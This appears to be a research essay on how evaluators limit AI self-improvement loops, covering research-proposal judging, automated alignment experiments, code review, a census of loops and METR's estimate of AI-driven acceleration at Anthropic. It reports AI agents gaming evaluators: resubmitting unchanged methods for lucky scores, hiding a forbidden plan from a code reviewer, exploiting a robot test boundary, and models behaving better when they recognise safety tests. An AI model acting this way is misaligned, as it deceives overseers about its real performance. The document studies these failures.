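The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations read finished papers, where weak results were visible. A research loop also needs an evaluator before it uses a week of computing on a badly designed experiment. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models judge experiments at this stage. They removed the results from submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, leaving the hypothesis and the experimental plan. They then asked 12 models whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis.

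The conference reviewers' scores for soundness served as the reference. By that standard, 641 of the 1,099 proposals were sound and 458 were not. Ho and colleagues left out papers with middling scores, so the task was easier than sorting ordinary submissions. They also tried stricter instructions, which told the models to mark a proposal as unsound unless it was clearly strong. These are the averages over the 12 models:

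| Instructions | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% |

With the standard instructions, the models were close to useless as a filter. If 10% of proposals were sound, 12% of the ones the models accepted would be sound. The strict instructions would raise that to 17%, but the models would then reject nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals.

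Rejecting many sound proposals may be acceptable in a search loop, because new ideas take almost no effort to generate and experiments are expensive. Under the strict instructions, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model, accepted 16.8% of the sound proposals and 4.4% of the unsound ones. If one proposal in ten were sound, about 30% of those it accepted would be sound. The loop would waste far fewer experiments, though about 70% of those it ran would still test unsound proposals.

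The verdicts also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, which is a more serious weakness. GPT-5.4 had the best balance of any model under the standard instructions, accepting 74.6% of the sound proposals and 35.4% of the unsound ones. Under the strict instructions, it rejected all 1,099 proposals. A developer could look for wording between the two, but would need labelled proposals to tune it on, and those labels might not carry over to proposals that an AI system wrote.

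The reference labels also have a weakness, because the conference reviewers had read the whole paper, including the results, and some of their low scores may reflect problems that nobody could have seen in the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Under the standard instructions, the models accepted 64.8% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound, which is still a strong bias towards approval. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so it isn't clear how often two would have agreed. The newest models in the test, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest.

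The evaluator clearly failed in this test, and the shadow evaluations show the harm such a failure can do. Badly designed tests led those agents to drop ideas that the experts found promising. A reliable judge of experimental plans might have stopped the tests before the agents dropped the ideas.

### A training method that people had already found

It is easier to agree on whether a new training method improves a model's performance than on whether a paper is good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test that measures this kind of improvement, developed by the authors' organisation, Epoch AI. The test starts from a recent human paper that introduced a better machine-learning method and that the AI models have never seen. Agents then try to find their own method that produces an equally large improvement.

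For the first round, Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing, but their best efforts reached 15% of the human method's gain.

Ambiguous quality can't explain much of this shortfall, since the target was a measured gain. The agents didn't find an idea as good as the human one. But the comparison is demanding, because Epoch picked a method that had worked well enough to publish, and a typical human team with the same budget might also have fallen short of it. The comparison also covers only one method, so agents might come closer to matching another.

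Owen and Bye's article is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", a warning against relying on an agent's own account of its success. More recent models still fall short on less well-defined work. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

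### Alignment research with benchmarks to climb

Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the experts rejected, did much better at research when people had built the evaluator beforehand. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked it to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each iteration, an agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, trained a model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring.

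Every problem had between three and five benchmarks. For each benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline was the model's score before the agent's training, and the optimum was a perfect score. The development score was the geometric mean of the shares of this gap that a method closed on each benchmark, found by multiplying the n shares together and taking the nth root. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve.

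Methods also had to preserve the model's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The evaluator disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This rule makes it hard for a large gain on one quality to hide a serious failure on another, although a method that caused a modest loss of ability could still pass if the measurements were noisy.

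The gains held up on tests outside the loop. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers also applied one leading method for each problem to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted. Finally, they ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The treated models behaved better on almost every problem and at almost every conversation length. Petri was the cleanest of these tests because the researchers did not use its results to select methods, whereas they had used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further.

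The agents reduced the problems without eliminating them. In two sycophancy runs with the full system, for example, the best methods closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

In one variation, the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, and the improvement did not generalise. The main change was that the evaluator covered less of the behaviour that people cared about, which was enough to confine the improvement to the test.

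Fast scores may also have mattered more than good initial ideas. The team asked 28 experienced safety researchers to devise methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison is unfair, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The humans had no chance to test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But new runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs without one. Agents could get a score every half hour, which apparently let them make up for a worse starting point.

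The agents sometimes tried to exploit the evaluator. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Selecting the best of many noisy scores has the same inflating effect even when no agent intends it. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer that checked their code. Only one flagged method, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. However, the monitor that confirmed the cheating was Claude Opus 4.8 itself, so it may have missed tricks that the model doesn't recognize as cheating.

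In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Training used only about 2,400 examples. This looks like a step towards recursive improvement, but Petri was no longer an independent test because it also supplied the score used during development.

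All of this depended on problems that people had already defined and measured. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about the rest of alignment research, where important tasks are hard to supervise. They fear that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents overlook, leading a developer to conclude wrongly that a new system is safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that their results may not extend to such work.

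Agents at Prime Intellect, an AI company, had the even simpler target of training a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. Even this score was slightly noisy. The public leaderboard had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own check. Runs in which agents measured this noise themselves tended to finish near the top. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, so having a good measure of progress helped them refine known ideas more than find new ones.

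The evaluator doesn't explain the whole difference between these successes and the shadow evaluations. The alignment agents had to beat an untreated model, which is much easier than writing a publishable paper, and their experiments took half an hour, so they could fail often. General ability can't be the whole explanation either, because the same model did both kinds of work.

### Physical tasks and slow experiments

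In robotics, it is usually obvious whether a robot has completed its task, but this gives an improvement loop little guidance until the robot first succeeds. In a study by Wang (2026), a system went through 123 rounds of changes to a robot's skills. The changes it accepted had passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use the study as an example of a development score that conflicts with an audit.

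The audit in this case was accurate, but it gave every candidate the same result and so couldn't guide the search. The loop needs a score that reflects partial progress, and tests of separate skills can provide one only if passing them brings the system closer to completing the whole task. Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a cupboard and can pass separate tests for gripping cups and opening doors. If it still fails every time because the door swings shut while it fetches the cup, improving its grip further won't help.

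The repeated passes show that the proposer could satisfy its evaluator. Better tests might still not have led to success, because the robot or the model controlling it may have lacked some other ability the task required.

In laboratory science, the loop also has to wait for experiments. Robin, a system that the nonprofit FutureHouse introduced in 2025, searched for drugs to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed drugs, people tested them on retinal cells, and Robin analysed the results and suggested what to try next. The first round led to a follow-up experiment on gene activity and then a second round, which identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. The project took about two and a half months from conception to finished paper, so a round took weeks. At the pace of the alignment agents, which scored about 150 methods in two days, a loop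 could have tested more than 5,000 candidates in that time.

Even then, Robin's score measured only how well cells in a dish took up debris, an early substitute for whether ripasudil preserves patients' sight. Finding that out requires clinical trials, which take years.

AI research can run into the same delay. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only after a model has worked for days, and that developers might need many such runs to measure them reliably. They therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

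### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

Automated tests can quickly check whether code works, but a project's maintainers also want it to be readable, follow the project's conventions, come with its own tests and be easy to change later. METR compared these two standards in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. About 38% of the attempts passed the tests, but none was fit to merge as it stood. The usual problems were missing tests and documentation, poor formatting and low-quality code.

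A larger comparison followed in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers are noisy evaluators too. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that METR mixed in, although the projects had already merged those patches. The estimate of one half already allows for this. The result shows that the tests measure only part of what maintainers want, and fixing the flawed benchmark tests that reject correct repairs would not change that. It doesn't show that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch.

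A loop that selected patches by their test results might even widen the gap, for example by adding special cases that pass one more test but make the program harder to maintain.

For now, people fill the gap by reviewing the code, and their time is limited. A study of 802 developers working with AI coding tools found that their merged output doubled and that review had become the constraint (He et al., 2026). Suppose a team's reviewers could handle 40 patches a week and used to receive 20. If AI tools let the programmers write ten times as many, the reviewers would receive 200, but the team could merge at most 40 a week, twice the old number. Writing code even faster would only lengthen the queue. If half the patches were unfit to merge, the reviewers would spend half their time on rejections, and the team would merge 20 a week, the same as before.

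The doubling is an increase in output that passed human review, so it is better evidence than a count of lines written, but it doesn't show that the software became twice as useful. Reviewers under pressure may also become less careful, which would make merged output a less reliable score than it was before the tools arrived.

A team could reduce its reviewers' workload by letting an AI model approve some of the patches. Reviews would be quicker, but the model would make its own errors. In the Red Queen experiments, for example, the early code reviewers approved almost every patch, so they would have cleared the queue without improving the code.

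### Whether the evaluator or something else was holding the work back

The evaluator was most clearly the bottleneck in software, where tests miss several qualities that maintainers want and the people who can judge those qualities don't have enough time. It was also the bottleneck in judging research proposals, and it became one in the alignment experiments when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise. Robin's evaluator held the work back more by being slow than by making any known error. The evaluator was probably the bottleneck in the robotics study too, though a missing ability could also explain the result.

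Epoch's test is the clearest case of a limit other than scoring, because the agents had a measurable target and still achieved only 15% of the human gain. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' main failure was not acting on largely correct criticism, and poorly calibrated reviews made this worse.

The proposer and evaluator are harder to separate in research, because much of a researcher's work is judging which ideas to pursue and when to give up on one. Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that choosing what is worth evaluating is a separate bottleneck from checking results, and that stronger verification doesn't remove it. The agents in the shadow evaluations had trouble with this choice.

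A further experiment could help separate the two explanations. The original authors could review the agents' drafts halfway through and say which faults were fatal. If the final papers were then much better, the AI reviewers had been holding the agents back. If the agents again responded by adding caveats, even expert reviews would not be enough.

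## Which domains have scores that a loop can use

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 22 domains to see where search loops exist and how they score their work, as part of its argument for its own self-improving system, MetaRSI. This approach is cruder than a case study but broader. Case studies can show what went wrong in a single project, but not whether weak evaluators generally keep search loops out of a field.

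A system qualified for the census if it used its own results to change its data, harness or weights, started the next round from the changed version, and reported a score on a named benchmark. These criteria exclude systems such as AlphaEvolve, which mostly improve something other than themselves. Tan and colleagues found 45 such qualifying systems in papers from 2022 to August 2026. Some worked in more than one domain, so the census lists 55 loops. Each domain is on a five-rung ladder based on how people check work in that domain.

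| Rung | Evaluator | Domains | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executable tests or exact answers | 9 | 41 |
| 2 | Simulation | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | Reproduction of a reported result | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Physical trial with an instrument | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Expert rubric with no correct answer | 6 | 1 |

Of the 55 loops, 53 are on the first three rungs, though only two of those are on rung 3. The rank correlation between a domain's rung and its number of loops is −0.75, so domains that are harder to check tend to have fewer loops.

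Models also tend to do better in domains that are easy to check, so their ability could explain the pattern. Tan and colleagues had a capability score, usually accuracy on a benchmark, for 17 of the domains. Across these, the number of loops correlates with capability at 0.64. They calculated partial correlations, which compare two quantities after subtracting what a third would predict. With capability held fixed, rung still predicts the number of loops (r = −0.67, p = 0.005). With rung held fixed, the correlation for capability falls to 0.45 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). They conclude that verification, not capability, sets the frontier of self-improvement, and call this a law.

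### What scores leave out in each domain

The table below combines the loop counts with the main weakness of each kind of score. Tan and colleagues did not record how quickly feedback arrives, so the times are rough estimates.

| Domain | Evaluator | Speed of feedback | Loops | Main gap between score and true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Test suites | Seconds to minutes | 22 | Tests miss maintainability and some inputs |
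| Mathematics | Exact answers, proof checkers | Seconds to minutes | 8 | A correct result may not be interesting |
| Kernel and chip design | Timing on hardware, circuit simulation | Seconds to days | No separate count | A fast design may fail on rare inputs |
| Simulation-based science and engineering | Simulators | Minutes to days | 0 | The simulator may omit a physical effect |
| AI research | Reproduction of a reported result | Hours to days | 1 | Reproducing a result doesn't show what to study next |
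| Robotics | Physical trials | Minutes per trial | 1 | Passing skill tests may not complete the task |
| Wet-lab biology | Instrument readings | Days to weeks | 0 | Cells in a dish may not predict effects in patients |
| Medicine | Expert rubrics, diagnostic labels | Seconds for labels, years for patient outcomes | 0 | Correct diagnoses on test cases may not improve health |
| Law | Expert rubrics | Hours to days | 1 | Narrow tests cover little of a lawyer's work |
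| Economics | Expert rubrics | Days for a review, years for outcomes | 0 | A convincing analysis may predict badly |
| History | Expert rubrics | Days to weeks | 0 | Experts may disagree, and no later result settles it |

The code category combines three of the census's domains, and mathematics combines two. The other 22 loops are mostly in games and other simulated environments, question answering, and web research.

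Even in code, a score can rise much faster than general ability. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give the example of the Mendel Gödel Machine, whose accuracy on the 60 coding tasks used in its search rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The resulting harness also improved on two other coding benchmarks, but only by 10.0 and 13.3 points, less than a third of the gain on the search tasks.

In medicine, a system called ECG-RSI learned to read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Over three rounds, its error rate on the cases that supplied feedback fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when its results on three of the seven got worse. The error rate on the feedback cases alone would have given little reason to stop after the second round.

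In the robotics loop that never completed its task in 123 rounds, the agent exploited the test for reaching a target. The test used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on its surface. People had to repair the harness about twice for every skill the loop accepted.

A loop can discard a failed program with almost no loss, but a failed physical experiment may also take days, use up a sample or damage a robot. Tan and colleagues suggest testing candidates first in simulation, then in a cheap bench experiment, and only then on the real instrument, with a person authorising any step that the loop can't undo. These precautions would reduce waste but make the loop depend on how well the earlier tests predict results on the real instrument.

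### How firm the correlation is

Tan and colleagues publish the data for every domain, so it is easy to repeat their calculation with different assumptions. The first assumption concerns the rungs, which they assigned themselves. Under their rule, a domain's rung depends on what checks the answers in its practice benchmark, the one closest to real work. For three domains, the rung doesn't match the practice benchmark listed elsewhere in the paper. They put research mathematics on rung 1, although its practice benchmark consists of open problems whose proofs need review. They put machine-learning research on rung 3 and wet-lab work on rung 4, although a computer scores both practice benchmarks. Following the rule literally would move research mathematics to rung 5 and the other two domains to rung 1.

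The second concerns the capability scores. The software engineering score comes from Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, while the scores for economics, history, philosophy, health and engineering come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models would probably do much better on those five exams. Suppose they scored 90% on all of them.

| Version of the data | Rung and loops, capability held fixed | Capability and loops, rung held fixed |
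|---|---|---|
| As published | −0.67 | 0.45 |
| Three rungs changed | −0.63 | 0.59 |
| Five capability scores set to 90% | −0.73 | 0.26 |
| Both changes | −0.67 | 0.41 |

The correlation for rung hardly changes, so the link between checkable work and loops still holds despite these objections. The claim that capability doesn't matter is much weaker. With 17 domains, a partial correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be significant at the 5% level, and the one for capability exceeds that in the second version. Tan and colleagues write that their law would be refuted if loops tracked capability with rung held fixed, and in the second version they do. Even the published partial correlation for capability, 0.45, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.77, so capability could plausibly matter as much as rung does.

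There is also little evidence of a steady decline in loops from one rung to the next. Without the six rung-1 domains, the correlation between rung and loops across the other 11 is −0.26, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few domains. The main pattern is that fields with tests or exact answers have many loops, simulated games have some, and nearly everything else has almost none.

Tan and colleagues added four domains in August 2026 because newly found systems didn't fit the existing ones. All four are on rungs 1 and 2, and together they contain 16 of the 55 loops. Adding domains only when they contain loops could exaggerate the correlation, since nobody added checkable domains without loops. But the correlation was already −0.79 in the earlier census of 18 domains and 22 loops, so the additions didn't create it.

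### Where loops exist and where they could work

The census includes only loops that researchers chose to build and publish, so it can't show where loops would succeed. If a loop could work equally well in every domain but cost a hundred times as much to build in medicine as in code, the counts might look much as they do now. Tan and colleagues attribute the pattern to researchers building loops where checking is cheap. That is a good reason to expect more loops in code, but it doesn't imply that a loop in history would fail.

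The census's entry rules also favor work that a computer can check, because a system must report a result on a named benchmark, and benchmarks are easier to make for that kind of work. The census would leave out an agent that improved its own research methods if a historian judged the results by reading them. The count also doesn't measure how much each loop improved its system or how many attempts failed before anyone published a success.

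Tan and colleagues argue that progress now depends on closing loops in new fields, and they offer MetaRSI as a way to do it, so they also have a position to defend. They single out economics, medicine, law, history and philosophy, where they say models are already competent but there is no checkable target. Most of the evidence for that competence comes from multiple-choice exams. In medicine, for example, the best score on an exam benchmark is 97.4%, while the best on a simulated consultation with a patient is 62.1%. The consultation score comes from an older model, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, a model that passes the exam may not be good enough at the job for a better evaluator to help. MetaRSI's experiments used code and closed-form science questions, so they don't test whether new evaluators would lead to progress in harder fields.

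A whole domain is probably too large a unit for judging whether a loop can use its scores. The one loop in law predicted which criminal charge applied to a case, which Tan and colleagues describe as rung-1 work inside a rung-5 discipline. The same system also worked on single-cell genomics, and it appears to account for the only loops recorded in either field. Tan and colleagues also point out that a materials laboratory could run a loop on one stage of its work, such as predicting a compound's properties, without automating the synthesis.

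A later search by Chen, Zhu and Zheng supports this view. Unlike the earlier census, they also included loops that improve a separate target. They found at least six loops with medical tasks, where the census had none. In four of the six, labels or other objective checks determined what was correct. They also found a system for quantitative trading research and a chip-design project called Redwood, which was presented as an early demonstration of recursive self-improvement but did not include measurements of its improvement loop. Medicine therefore has some scores that a loop can use, such as agreement with a labelled scan, but they cover only part of a doctor's work.

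Likewise, only some parts of AI research have scores that a loop can use. A loop can measure the speed of a kernel in seconds and the accuracy of a small trained model in hours, but it has no comparable score for whether a research question is worth asking.

### The same pattern in 1,250 papers

In a survey published in July 2026, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of papers. Their finding is only qualitative, because they did not rate how much improvement each paper reported. Doing so would have been difficult, since a five-point gain on a coding benchmark has no obvious equivalent in translation.

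Their collection also has limits as a sample. They capped the number of papers from each search, which favoured recent work, and 74% of the papers date from 2026. They sorted the papers by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts, and a single annotator made corrections. About 54 of the 379 papers in a supplementary search were off topic. That search looked for more work on evaluators, so the 318 papers in that category don't show how much attention researchers in general give to evaluators.

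The pattern also has exceptions. Chen and colleagues cite a method that improves a model's code by training it on its own sampled answers, with no tests, teacher or reward. They say it is still unclear how far such gains can go. A loop can evidently make some progress without an outside score, perhaps because the training helps the model use its existing abilities more consistently.

The survey and the census don't provide independent evidence either, because both draw on the same literature, including many of the same well-known systems, and researchers' preference for easily scored tasks would affect both. A better test would be to give teams equal budgets to build loops in, say, code, chemistry and history, and then have outside experts measure the gains.

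### What studies of self-improvement report

An executable score makes it cheap to run a loop, and it should also make it cheap to audit the result. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often researchers do this. In October 2026 they searched a preprint archive for papers whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement. They found 114 studies that had run an improvement loop, 90 of which described their own system as recursively self-improving. These are the figures for the 90:

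| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 (90%) |
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 (60%) |
| Audits at several rounds or checkpoints | 39 (43%) |
| Comparison with another method at equal budget | 33 (37%) |
| Audits of two or more complete reruns | 20 (22%) |
| Development and audit scores for the same rounds | 10 (11%) |

The drop from 90% to 60% matters because many studies used their test tasks to make a choice, such as which version to report, or didn't explain how they kept the tasks separate. Few studies repeated their runs, so most can't show whether their loop works reliably or succeeded once by chance. One medical study that repeated its runs found that the best result from a single run often did not recur.

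Good scores are more common than good audits, even in domains that are easy to check. Of the 90 studies, 65 were in domains where tests, labels or simulators determine what is correct. Of these, 60% evaluated on tasks not used for selection, the same share as in the other 25 studies. The two groups differed mainly in their graders. Among the 25 studies with open-ended or mixed work, one used only human raters for its audit, four used only a model judge, 15 combined several kinds of grader, and five had no audit beyond the development tasks. A model judge used for an audit may share the errors of the judge used in the loop.

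Only 26 of the 90 studies reported enough to compare development gains with audited gains. In 22 of those 26 (85%), some development gains carried over only partly or not at all. That share may overstate how often loops fail in this way, because researchers who notice a gap have more reason to report both scores, and because some of the gaps concerned a baseline or a rejected candidate rather than the final system.

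These counts contain errors. A language-model assistant read the papers and proposed the first codes. A person then independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which codes came from the assistant. The third reader sided with the person 174 times and with the assistant three times. Assuming the assistant and the person were right whenever they agreed, the assistant's codes were wrong in about 19% of the 900 entries.

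Chen, Zhu and Zheng corrected the codes for the sampled studies and revised their coding rules, but the assistant also helped recode the rest, and nobody checked most of those codes individually. In the human-checked sample, 45% of the self-described recursive systems were evaluated on unused tasks and 14% had audited reruns. The headline figures of 60% and 22% may therefore be too high, though the sample contains only 22 such systems. The search also missed work that describes similar loops under other names.

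### Testing whether the improver got better

None of the evidence in the table shows whether a system got better at making further improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test for this. Suppose the owner of the date reader wants to know whether her coding agent has become better at improving programs after ten rounds of rewriting itself. She gives the original agent and the rewritten agent each a copy of the original date reader. Each agent can make 50 edits with the same computing budget. She then tests both programs on her 200 fresh dates. Since everything else is the same, a consistent difference across repeated trials must come from the agents.

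An ordinary run can't replace this test because the agent and the program change together. If the first round raises accuracy by ten points and the tenth round raises it by one, the agent may have got worse, or it may have already fixed the easy mistakes. If later gains are larger, the agent may have improved, or earlier edits may have made the code easier to change.

Matching the starting scores isn't enough either. Two programs might both score zero, but any agent can improve the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. An early agent that worked on the first would look far worse than a later agent that worked on the second, although the agents are equally good. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if the state of the program always determines which agent works on it, even unlimited data from ordinary runs can't show whether the later agent was better or its program was easier to improve. To find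 out, someone has to try an agent on a program that it would not otherwise have worked on.

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some comparison, but only four compare an earlier and a later improver from the same start at equal budget. Another three use the same start but don't state that the budgets were equal. Seven compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it is frozen. This comparison shows whether allowing changes helps overall, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a better improver, because the two runs soon work on different programs. The transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* is also not among the four, because the task agent moved to the new domain along with the agent that rewrites it.

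MetaRSI is one of the four that pass. It improved two copies of the same system, one with the original improver and one with an updated version. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In an earlier system, STOP, a program that improves other programs rewrote itself. The new version did better when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5. A third system, AIDE², ran the test without claiming a better improver. Over three runs each, its discovered agent finished at 0.780 and a human-designed one at 0.782, which the paper reported as inconclusive.

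The swap test controls for the starting point, but its result is only as reliable as the evaluator that scores the two products. Two of the four qualifying studies concern open-ended work. In one, MASS, a single model acts as the agent, the evaluator and the optimiser, and one of the two outside judges is a model that also wrote the practice tasks. The judges' scores showed gains, but the results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat.

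## Measurements inside AI companies and the dispute over them

In a swap test, researchers copy an agent and give the old and new versions the same program to improve. This works for a small system but not for an AI company, where people and models work together for months on the next model. Researchers have instead measured how fast a company's models improve and tried to work out how much of that speed comes from AI. Whether the speed can last depends partly on how much of AI research has a score that a search loop can use.

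### The parts of AI research with legible scores

AI researchers can easily measure several of the things they try to improve. Every training run automatically produces a training loss, a number that falls as a language model gets better at predicting its training text. Researchers can also measure speed with a clock and get scores from coding and mathematics benchmarks within hours.

Anthropic tracks its models with a task of this kind. It gives a model training code and records how many times faster the model makes it run. The speedup has risen from about 3 times with an earlier Claude model to 52 times with a later one. METR (2026) used a related task, a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun competition, to test Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. Neither task measures how much faster a company's research goes. A 52-fold speedup on one piece of code may mean only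 that the code had a lot of room for improvement. By comparison, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

It's harder to know whether a gain will hold at scale. A full-size training run costs too much to repeat for every idea, so researchers test ideas on small models and judge which ones will help a large one. The best-of-N formula gives a rough idea of how much the correlation between small and full-size results matters. If a team picks the best of 100 ideas by their results on small models, and those results correlate at 0.9 with the results at full size, the expected gain is 2.26 units, against 2.51 with a perfect correlation. If the correlation is 0.3, the expected gain is 0.75, even if the team measures the small models without error. Some methods may help only in large models, and small runs would miss them.

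Safety is also hard to score. METR's *Notes* describes a study in which agents explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake. If a model behaves better when it recognises a safety test, its score overstates how safely it behaves elsewhere. A loop that selected models by this score could favour those that are good at recognising tests.

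### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of research speed at an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and figures on training compute, and they held about 15 interviews with key staff.

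The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

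METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. If the 80% applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasons that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but don't explain why it has lasted. Anthropic removed most of the detailed argument for the 80% from the public version.

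New training methods, rather than AI's role in research, may explain at least part of the change. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability have sped up across the industry. The curve that best predicted held-out data consisted of two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. A company that switched from ordinary models to reasoning models would therefore progress faster even if AI had no part in its research. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

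METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. It also found no highly significant autonomous contribution by AI to the most important stages of training. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

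So people still do much of the judging at Anthropic. The doubling is good evidence that AI can speed up a loop that includes human evaluators, but much weaker evidence about a loop that relies on automated ones.

### What the index measures

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. If evaluators hold AI back, progress should be fastest where grading is easy, so a doubling on this index fits that view as well as it fits the view that evaluators don't hold AI back.

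METR gives further reasons why the figure could be too high or too low. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

"Twice as fast" also depends on the units. Suppose a company's best model scores 100, 110 and 130 in three successive years, so the yearly gain doubles from 10 points to 20. If a point near 130 represents half as much real improvement as a point near 100, the pace hasn't changed. The confidence interval covers uncertainty about the trend but not about the scale.

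The index may not be a true audit either. If Anthropic's researchers use some of its benchmarks to choose between training methods, the index is closer to a development score, and that selection would have inflated it.

### The threshold of a twofold speed-up

Whether the figure is above or below two matters to Anthropic because of a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development.

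Estimates of the speed-up have crept towards the threshold:

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Below 2 |
| Private version of the same report | Just below 2, possibly above |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5, with no sustained doubling |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 |

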